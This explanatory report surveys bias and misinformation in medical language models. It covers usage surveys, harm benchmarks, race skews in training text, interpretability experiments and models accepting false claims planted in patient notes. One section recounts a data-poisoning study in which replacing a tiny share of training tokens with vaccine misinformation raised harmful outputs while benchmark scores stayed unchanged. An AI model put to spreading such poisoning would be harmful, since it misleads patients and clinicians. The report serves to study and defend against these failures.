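# Bias and misinformation in medical language models, and guardrails that enforce fairness

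## What medical language models do and where bias and false information enter

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. A medical language model is any such program that people use for clinical or health questions, whether it is a general chatbot like ChatGPT or a product built for doctors. These models answer patients' questions, summarise medical records, sort patients by urgency (triage) and suggest tests and treatments to clinicians (decision support). This report covers two of the ways their answers can go wrong. Some answers treat one group of patients worse than another for no medical reason, and some rest on false medical claims. The two faults overlap because several of the most persistent false claims in medicine are about race.

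### Who uses them

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is triage without a clinician. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use chatbots for health information each month, up from 17% two years earlier.

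Some of these people turn to AI because they have trouble getting care. In an earlier KFF poll, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using AI, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the AI's answers. Kikuchi and colleagues report higher use among Hispanic adults (39%) and Black adults (35%) than among white adults (29%). A model that worked badly for Black or Hispanic patients would therefore affect people who rely on it more than average.

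The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of US physicians use at least one AI tool in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offers. The survey covers all kinds of AI, but several of the most common uses are typical language model tasks: 28% of physicians use AI to summarise charts, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Even chart summaries may be harmful, because a doctor who reads the summary instead of the chart won't see what the summary left out.

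### How often an answer could do serious harm

The most careful current measure is *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark whose latest version covers models released in 2026. It uses 100 cases from ten specialties, drawn from written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Details were altered so that nobody could identify the patients. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

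Physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a score of 9 means that omitting it could. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed. The model under test writes a plan in its own words, and a second model matches the plan against the rated actions. The second model agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

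Across 20 language models and 4 clinical search tools, following a system's plan exactly as written could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or warning. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead, with preventive medication and a slower drip.

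*First, do NOHARM* states explicitly that these percentages do not measure how often patients are harmed. The grader is strict and often counts an action as omitted when a plan implies it but does not state it. The cases are puzzling outpatient problems, harder than most visits. Doing nothing, which the team scored as a control, carried more potential for harm than following any of the language models.

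In ordinary use, a doctor also filters the plan before it reaches the patient, but imperfectly. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. Patients who ask a chatbot directly have no such filter. The closest figure for them is second-hand. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patients' questions were unsafe.

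All of these are averages over patients, so they don't show differences between groups. A system that errs in 3% of cases overall might err in 2% of cases for a large group and 8% for a small one.

### Bias, misinformation and guardrails

In this report, bias means a systematic difference in a model's output between patient groups that has no clinical justification. For example, a model is biased if it repeatedly recommends morphine for white patients but ibuprofen for Black patients with the same arm fracture and pain score. A single such difference may be chance, since these models can give different answers to the same question.

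A definition of bias needs to exclude differences that have a clinical reason. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies and defined demographic bias broadly, as systematic variation in outputs by characteristics such as gender, race or age. They found bias reported in 22 of the 24, and caution that studies that find none are less likely to be published. Read literally, their definition would also include good medical practice. A 25-year-old woman with sudden pain low in the abdomen needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her. A man with the same pain doesn't. A model that ordered identical tests for both would treat them equally but put the woman in danger. Testing only the woman for pregnancy is a warranted difference, meaning a difference in recommendation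 between groups that clinical evidence supports.

Medical misinformation is a health claim that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. One example is the claim that antibiotics cure colds. Another is the belief that Black people have thicker skin than white people. This belief also leads to bias, because people who reason from it and models that reproduce it are liable to underestimate Black patients' pain.

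A guardrail is a mechanism, used during training or when the model is in use, that prevents, corrects or blocks an unacceptable output, or refers it to a person for review. For example, a hospital's software could run every request for pain relief a second time with the patient's race removed, and hold the answer for a pharmacist to review if the recommendation changes.

### From training text to answer

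**Pretraining** comes first. A developer gathers a large body of text, including web pages, books, journal articles and sometimes medical records, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats across the whole collection.

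Language models learn which words are likely to follow others, without any test of whether a sentence is true. Errors that many people repeat therefore become probable in the same way as facts do. Bias enters the same way. If notes about one group of patients mention weak painkillers more often, the model becomes more likely to mention weak painkillers after words that describe that group. Gaps in the data can also cause bias. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, a review of 38 studies, point to collections of skin photographs in which some skin tones are scarce.

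**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, either example answers written by people or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It turns a model that predicts text into one that answers questions. A medical company may also add its own clinical examples. The people who write and judge the answers bring their own errors and prejudices, and the model produces more of the kinds of answers they reward.

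Developers' choices at this stage and in the model's design can change treatment advice considerably. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues cite a study in which Google's Gemini was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4 to recommend strong opioids, and they classify this as bias that comes from the model. Under the definition above, this difference between the two products would be bias only if one of them favoured some patients over others.

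**The prompt** is everything the model receives when somebody uses it: the question, the software company's standing instructions, and often notes from the patient's record. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so any information about the particular patient must be in the prompt. The model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the text before it, and the software usually chooses among them partly at random, based on those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

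The model uses every word of the prompt to compute its recommendation, so any word, including a surname or "homeless", can trigger an association from pretraining and change the recommendation for an individual patient. The prompt can also introduce new bias or false information. A previous doctor may have written "drug-seeking" in the notes about someone in real pain, or copied forward a diagnosis that was wrong from the start. A patient may ask a question based on a false belief.

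**Retrieval** software searches guidelines or journal articles and adds what it finds to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The clinical search tools in *First, do NOHARM* work this way and did better than the general models, so retrieval may well do more good than harm. It can still bring back a withdrawn paper or a superseded guideline. Some older guidelines also contain race-based medicine, meaning rules that treat race as a biological cause, and retrieving one of these gives the model biased information from a source that looks reputable.

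**The reader** is the last point where bias can enter, as the model's answers begin to affect care. A clinician might accept the model's advice for some patients and override it for others, or a hospital might use a model on a population quite different from the one it was tested on. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues call this deployment bias. None of the 38 studies they reviewed had assessed it directly.

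### Undertreated pain

The prejudices in the training text have a history outside computing, most clearly in how clinicians judge pain. No blood test or scan measures pain, so clinicians rely largely on what the patient says, which leaves room for assumptions about who exaggerates and who can bear more.

In 1993, the emergency physician Knox Todd and colleagues published a study of 139 patients with broken long bones at a Los Angeles emergency department. They found that 55% of Hispanic patients received no pain medicine, compared with 26% of non-Hispanic white patients. The study was small, but fractures make a good test because an X-ray shows the injury whatever the doctor thinks of the patient.

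Clinicians' beliefs may be part of the reason. In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues reported that about half of 222 white medical students and residents in the United States endorsed at least one false statement about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. The experiment shows how false beliefs can distort judgement, but the patients were hypothetical, so it is less certain how far the participants would have acted on those beliefs with real patients.

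A model trained on records of unequal care learns from them even if they contain no false beliefs. A chart that lists a fracture and no painkiller may accurately record what happened. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues note that historical data in general can be technically accurate and still lead a model to reproduce past inequities, and they name undertreatment of pain as a possible result. Deleting every false statement from the training text would not fix this part of the problem.

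### An algorithm that ranked patients by cost

The best-known example of accurate data producing an unfair result involves commercial software that is not a language model. US health systems use this software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

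The bias arose because the program predicted health care costs. Its designers wanted to rank patients by need, but illness is hard to reduce to a single number, and cost data were already available. Cost depends on how ill people are and also on how much care they get. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year; the other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs $7,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower, though that patient needs at least as much help. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that in the United States, unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients. The program could therefore reproduce this gap even though race was not among its inputs.

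Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, attributes the case partly to a lack of understanding among the people who ran such systems, and presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The hypothesis is plausible, but cost looked like a good measure of health by some ordinary tests of predictive accuracy, so even a well-trained buyer could have missed the fault unless they asked what the score was predicting.

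During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. In a clinical note, that text records what a clinician decided, which is about as good a proxy for what the patient needed as cost was for illness. It works well enough on average, but worst for the patients whom clinicians undertreated.

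## How skewed and false training text shapes a model

A language model picks up the frequencies in its training text because of how training scores its predictions. At each point in the text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log p, called the loss. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss.

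Suppose the training text contains 100 case reports with the words "The patient with sarcoidosis was a 45-year-old", and 60 continue with "Black" and 40 with "white". (Sarcoidosis is a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form, usually in the lungs. The numbers are invented.) If the model gives "Black" a probability of p and "white" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and 0.87 at p = 0.3. It is lowest, at 0.67, when p = 0.6, which is the share in the text, regardless of the share among real patients with sarcoidosis.

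Real text seldom repeats a sentence exactly, so a model can't just keep a table of counts. It uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so adjusting them for one sentence also changes its predictions for similar sentences. This lets it answer questions nobody has written down before. It also means a link between "sarcoidosis" and "Black" can affect the model's predictions about a patient with a cough and swollen glands whose notes never mention sarcoidosis.

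Some of these links are medically useful. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so a doctor may reasonably consider it sooner in a Black patient. A link is a problem when it is much stronger in the model than in the population, or when it has no medical basis.

### Race and disease in 1.2 trillion tokens

Few companies disclose their training text, but researchers have built public collections that resemble it. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched one called RedPajama, which contains 1.2 trillion tokens and imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They found mentions of 18 diseases and checked whether a race or gender term appeared within 50 words of each. Gender terms appeared near 43% of the disease mentions and race terms near only 8%. The table breaks down the race terms by group.

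| Group | Share of race terms near a disease | Share of US population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Black people therefore appear almost four times as often as their share of the population would suggest. Part of this excess may be measurement error, because "black" is also a colour and may have produced false matches. Another part probably arises because readers and writers assume that a patient is white unless the text says otherwise, so white patients often go unlabelled. Hansen and colleagues call this the "white default". It could produce roughly the ratio in the table if writers mentioned Black and white patients in proportion to their numbers but stated the race of Black patients about six times as often.

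The skew can still be harmful even if its explanation is innocent. A model trains only on what is written, and the text doesn't identify white patients as white when authors leave out their race. When someone asks the model to describe a patient and include the patient's race, the most relevant passages are the ones that state race, and those passages are skewed.

The right proportions are also unclear. Hansen and colleagues point out that text matched exactly to the census could make small groups such as Pacific Islanders disappear from a model's answers. The mix of patients also differs by disease. The team found that, compared with estimates of actual patients, the text mentioned Black people too often for every disease except hepatitis B.

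They then compared the text with descriptions of patients written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. For high blood pressure, the text slightly overrepresented Black patients, and GPT-4 greatly overrepresented them. This is consistent with a model absorbing a skew from its training text, but it doesn't explain why the skew grew.

Counts of nearby words can't fully explain GPT-4's output about tuberculosis. The text underrepresents Hispanic people among tuberculosis patients, but GPT-4 overrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may form a strong association from a small amount of text, or reach it through a third concept, such as poverty. A model might connect tuberculosis with crowded housing in one set of documents and crowded housing with Hispanic families in another, even if few documents mention all three.

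*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared training text, the models trained on it and the true rates of disease. The team counted how often racial terms appeared with each of 89 diseases in The Pile, another public collection. White terms led for 87 of them, which looks like the opposite of the RedPajama result. However, the count did not separate "white" as a race from uses such as "white blood cells", because the software the team tried for this was too slow for so much text. In a collection full of medical papers, this could add a great many false matches. Both studies show that the text differs from the population, but their exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

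Chen and colleagues tested the models with ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and recorded the probability each model gave each version. These probabilities ranked the groups for each disease. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of groups in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs agree, −1 if all disagree and 0 if they split evenly. Five groups make ten pairs, so six agreements and four disagreements give (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

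Two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile. Their rankings of demographic groups for each disease had almost no correlation with true rates, which were available for 15 of the 89 diseases. The rankings usually correlated somewhat more strongly with the training text, especially for gender. For race, the models and the text often ranked different groups first. Models trained on other data, including Llama 3 and Mistral, did no better against the true rates, with a best correlation of 0.33 and a median of −0.05. Neither fine-tuning nor further training on medical text fixed this. Llama 2 and Mistral tended to rank Black patients first when questioned in English and Spanish, and white patients first in Chinese and French.

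This test is a little unfair. The true ranking uses rates (cases per 10,000 people in each group), but the template is about who the patients "usually" are. White people are a majority in the United States, so they make up most patients with many diseases even where another group has a higher rate. A model that ranked white patients first for diabetes would complete the sentence correctly but lose marks. But a model that ranks Black patients first for most diseases is wrong by either measure.

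### Stereotyped patients

In January 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues published the study that made this problem widely known. They asked GPT-4 to write vignettes, short invented case descriptions like those used in medical teaching, for 18 conditions, and it exaggerated real differences between groups. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that 97% of GPT-4's rheumatoid arthritis patients were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 96% and 76%. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found similar exaggeration in OLMo, a smaller model whose developers publish its training text.

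GPT-4 answered immediately, whereas later "reasoning" models first write out intermediate steps. This makes them much better at mathematics and diagnosis, and it might also make them less likely to stereotype. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Sorich and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating Zack's method with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered ten versions of the request for each of the 18 conditions, 100 times per version, which produced 36,000 vignettes across the two models. The requests specified a US population.

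The reasoning models did no better. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's vignettes and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 15 points in GPT-4's. If 30% of real patients with a disease were Black, an excess of 44 points would mean that 74% of the patients in o3-mini's vignettes were. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. Gender shares were off by that much in 10, 12 and 12 conditions respectively.

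The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because Sorich and colleagues took its results from Zack's paper rather than rerunning it with the other models. Both reasoning models also date from January 2025, and current models are far more capable. Still, the study is good evidence that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring improvement in this respect.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests why. Sorich and colleagues read it for 20 vignettes and found that the model chose a patient's race or gender by noting that the disease is "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. That may be true, but a model that reasons this way every time will give almost every patient the same race, even if the group accounts for only slightly more than half of real cases. The evidence from 20 vignettes is only suggestive, but it would explain how a step that improves a diagnosis could make a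 stereotype worse.

Software settings can add to the effect. Many systems use a temperature setting, T, to control how random the choice of each token is. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.7, a 60% probability becomes 64%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. At that limit, even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would write about the larger group every time.

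Any one of these vignettes might be reasonable teaching material. A lecturer who needs a single case of sarcoidosis may well choose a Black woman in her forties. But if thousands of lecturers take their cases from the same few models, students will hardly ever see a case of the disease in a white man, and may be slower to recognise it in one. The vignettes don't show how a model would advise on treatment, and Sorich and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether a model that writes stereotyped cases also gives worse advice.

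### The association inside the model

Researchers can also look for these associations in the model's internal calculations. As a model processes each token, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which pass from one layer to the next. Ahsan and colleagues ran OLMo on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activations for the last word from one layer, and pasted them into the same layer while the model was writing a vignette about multiple sclerosis. If those activations encode gender, the vignette should then describe a male patient.

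When the researchers doubled the strength of the copied activations, every patient in the vignettes was male, and the quality of the writing changed little. They also copied the activations from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer into sentences about jobs, such as "The nurse was fired because", and the model switched from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. So the model uses the same internal signal for maleness in medical and other text, and the name of a disease can produce that signal, just as the word "male" can.

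The same technique changed a patient's race less reliably than their gender when applied to a single layer. It worked better when the researchers altered several neighbouring layers at once, and they conclude that information about race is more spread out across the model.

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can find more specific concepts. A model's individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. The SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a list of about 16,000. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a drug or a family relationship.

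They applied this to two small Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, as they processed hospital discharge summaries. Then they looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded strongly to "African-American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and "altercation with the police". The researchers saw a similar pattern in a larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b.

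A feature that responds to certain words might not influence the answers, so Ahsan and Wallace amplified it while the models answered whether the patient in each of 500 accounts of hospital stays was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

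The models had to state the patient's race at the start of each answer and explain their judgement. After amplification, the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black. In one example, the model originally answered that the note showed no sign of risk. Afterwards, it answered "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. None of the explanations from either model mentioned race as a reason, so a nurse reading them would have seen only ordinary clinical grounds and not what had changed the answer.

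Ahsan and Wallace describe their experiment as changing only the patient's race, but the feature they amplified also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so turning it up may have suggested violence to the model directly. The comparison with white patients is also inexact, because the team couldn't find a clean feature for white patients in the same layer and had to use one from a later layer. The experiment does show that these models represent Black identity and violence partly through the same feature, but not how much more often they would predict violence if a note simply called the patient Black.

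Switching off a feature that carries a stereotype helped in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a model for vignettes of patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching off the feature lowered that share to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. In vignettes of patients with fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, switching off the feature lowered the share of Black patients from 99% to 73%.

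The team then tried tasks closer to medical practice. The models either read a real account of a hospital stay, with a race added, and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or read a case and decided whether to offer pain relief. The added race shifted the answers in all five tests, though in one it favoured Black patients for pain relief. For fibroids, the odds of a "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for a Black patient as for a white patient with the same notes. This time the team switched off every feature they could find that related to race or ethnicity, seven in one model and nine in the other. Three of the five tests showed no improvement. In the fibroid test, the ratio fell only from about 1.7 to 1.6.

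Their explanation is that race in a full medical note is mixed up with clinical concepts and spread over many features. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found support for this in three other open models (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1). Signals about race were spread across many internal units and differed considerably between models. The models also used different units for explicit labels, such as "African American", than for indirect clues, such as a patient's country of origin or need for an interpreter.

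Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect clues alone. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Many of the white patients in these notes spoke Russian. The team then took cases where the models had made their most common mistake and reversed the influence of selected units. Changing units linked to explicit labels corrected at least three quarters of these cases, while changing units linked to indirect clues left much of the error in place. The team tested only guesses about race, so it is uncertain whether the same units affect diagnosis or treatment. But the result suggests that deleting the word "Black" from a record, or one feature from a model, will leave the model many other ways to make the same association.

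### False claims in the training text

Models learn false medical claims from training text, just as they learn skewed associations. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how much public training text supports 12 disputed or debunked claims. They searched for documents in which a claim's two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classified up to 100 documents per claim as supporting it, opposing it or doing neither. The table gives results for Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The percentages exclude documents that took no side.

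| Claim | Share of documents in support | Estimated number in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| The Gerson diet treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

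The claim that vaccines cause autism has by far the most supporting documents, but it also has a huge number of rebuttals. Hardly anyone refutes magnet therapy. Models' answers seem to reflect this difference. Jia and colleagues tested three models with public training text, and none of them denied the claims about magnets or fluoride. In the two models where they examined the relationship, false answers correlated more closely with the share of documents supporting a claim than with the number of those documents.

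That is roughly what the penalty described at the start of this section would produce. A model trained on 46,000 documents that support a claim and 100,000 that deny it will give the denial a higher probability. If only 330 documents support the claim and 170 deny it, the model will give the claim a higher probability, even though the claim appears far less often. The evidence is thin, covering 12 claims and a few small, old models, but if the pattern holds more generally, the riskiest falsehoods may be obscure ones that experts never bothered to rebut.

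The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with very few from research journals. Extra medical training gave no clear protection. When asked directly whether there was evidence for a claim, models adapted for medicine supported it 17% of the time, compared with 10% for general models. Both kinds did worse when the question assumed the claim was true, a weakness that has as much to do with the prompt as with the training text.

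Jia and colleagues could only observe a correlation. Showing that false text causes false answers requires training models that are identical except for the text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. In the version about vaccines, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

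So little false text could have an effect because most of a training collection has nothing to do with vaccines. If text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the collection (an invented figure), then false vaccine text amounting to 0.001% of the collection would be a tenth of all the vaccine text. As with magnets and fluoride, the balance of text on one topic may matter more than the overall amount.

The damaged models scored as well as undamaged ones on the standard tests developers use to compare medical models. The design of the tests explains much of this. According to the paper's supplement, the medical tests were mostly multiple-choice questions from licensing and entrance exams, along with yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is among the options, and the model only has to give it a higher probability than the others. To detect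 the harm, Alber and colleagues had to let the models complete phrases freely, such as a prompt about a vaccine's side effects, and have people read hundreds of the results.

The exams also cover all of medicine, while the false text concerned a few topics. If a damaged model got two extra vaccine questions wrong on one of the tests, which has 1,273 questions, its score would drop by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. A hospital therefore can't rule out such damage from a model's exam results. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations between medical concepts.

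Their models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the team reviewed raw text completions. Commercial chatbots are extensively fine-tuned, which might suppress some of the false claims, so the 4.8% figure is a poor guide to the risk in any current product. The finding about exam scores is more likely to apply to current products, since it depends mostly on the exam questions.

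### Race-based medicine in the journals

Removing blogs and commercial sites from the training text would get rid of many false claims but do little about race-based medicine, because respectable journals and textbooks presented many of its rules as correct for decades. The same supplement shows that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from research papers and abstracts in PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature, and a filter that favours trustworthy sources would keep these papers and abstracts.

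The best-known case is a formula for estimating how well a person's kidneys filter blood. A 2009 version used the patient's age, sex, race and blood level of creatinine (a waste product), and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A higher result indicates healthier kidneys. In the United States, an adult can generally start building up time on the waiting list for a donor kidney once the result is 20 or lower.

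Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same blood test result, 18 before any adjustment. If the patient is white, the result stays at 18, which is below the threshold of 20, so waiting time can begin. If the patient is Black, the result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so waiting time can't begin until the disease gets worse and the unadjusted result falls to about 17.3.

The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than white participants whose kidneys worked equally well. Many researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, on weak evidence, and the formula applied the average to every Black patient, whatever their build. In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. The national transplant network later banned the multiplier and told hospitals to correct the waiting times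 of Black patients whom the multiplier had delayed. The Associated Press reported that by the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit for an average of two more years of waiting.

Language models still produced the race-based formula for kidney function after doctors had begun to abandon it. In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions, five times each. Some questions concerned calculations for kidney function and lung capacity, and others asked about supposed racial differences in skin thickness or pain threshold. All four models gave some answers that contained race-based medicine. Answers from both OpenAI models justified the use of race in the kidney formula with the claim that Black people have more muscle mass.

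A model that applies the multiplier makes a false claim about Black patients' bodies that delays their treatment, so its answer contains both bias and misinformation. This error results from ordinary training on accurate copies of reputable documents. Papers published before 2021 describe the multiplier as standard practice, which it was at the time, and the training penalty doesn't distinguish between current and obsolete rules.

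Companies have since replaced all four models. Newer models have had more chance to train on articles about the change, and the nine questions are now so well known that developers can easily correct the answers. But a correct answer to a direct question is limited evidence. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, all four general models rejected the claim that chelation (a treatment for metal poisoning) cures cancer when asked whether there was evidence for it, but three gave at least partly misleading answers when asked how it worked. Omiye and colleagues also found that a model could give a race-based answer in one run and an acceptable one in the next, so one acceptable answer doesn't show that a model has stopped using the rule.

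## How models take up false claims from notes, documents and questions

A model can answer a medical question correctly, then answer it wrongly when someone adds a false sentence to the prompt. The model retains what it learned in training, but the false sentence can outweigh it.

A model that ignored its prompt would be useless in medicine, since it would miss a patient's penicillin allergy and any guideline published after its training. Training also encourages models to rely on the prompt. The later parts of a document usually agree with the earlier ones, so during pretraining a model predicts better if it treats earlier statements as true. During fine-tuning, people tend to reward answers that follow their instructions and use their documents.

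In an example with invented numbers, a model gives a wrong option, D, a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. In its training text, the sentence "the correct answer is D" is 20 times as likely to appear with a question where D is right as with one where D is wrong. If the model had learned this pattern perfectly, it would multiply the odds by 20 when the sentence appeared in a prompt, giving 20 to 19, or just over 50%. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows how one sentence can overturn an answer the model would otherwise get right.

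Medical knowledge only partly protects models against false claims. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) found that models don't reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

### Errors in the patient record

Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out that a wrong diagnosis can spread this way until it looks like confirmed history. The chart that a model summarises then contains the same error several times, with no sign that anyone doubted it.

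Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the largest test of how models handle false claims in such text, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. They gave 20 models a total of 3.4 million prompts. The false claims came in three kinds of text, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study. These were real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written and checked.

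The basic prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information. Models still accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on the trade site HealthManagement.org. ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports a rate of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. The rate was also low for the doctors' scenarios. In one discharge note, the false line advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models treated it as ordinary advice.

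Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the claims differed as well as the style. Myths on Reddit have often been rebutted, but hardly anyone has rebutted the claim that cold milk helps a bleeding esophagus. The doctors' scenarios were also clinical text, yet models seldom accepted the false claims in them. A single false line may simply be harder to spot in a long note with many true ones.

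The team also presented each claim with ten kinds of bad argument. Most of these arguments made models less likely to accept the claim or made no clear difference. An appeal to popularity ("everyone does this") cut acceptance to about one in eight, perhaps because models have learned to associate such phrases with rumours. Only two arguments raised acceptance overall: an appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's endorsement, and a slippery slope, which warns that one disaster will lead to another. Neither made much difference to how often models accepted the Reddit myths.

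Models given extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to a commentary from the same journal that appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best. Size may explain part of this difference, since many open medical models are small. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%.

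### Bare assertions and invented evidence

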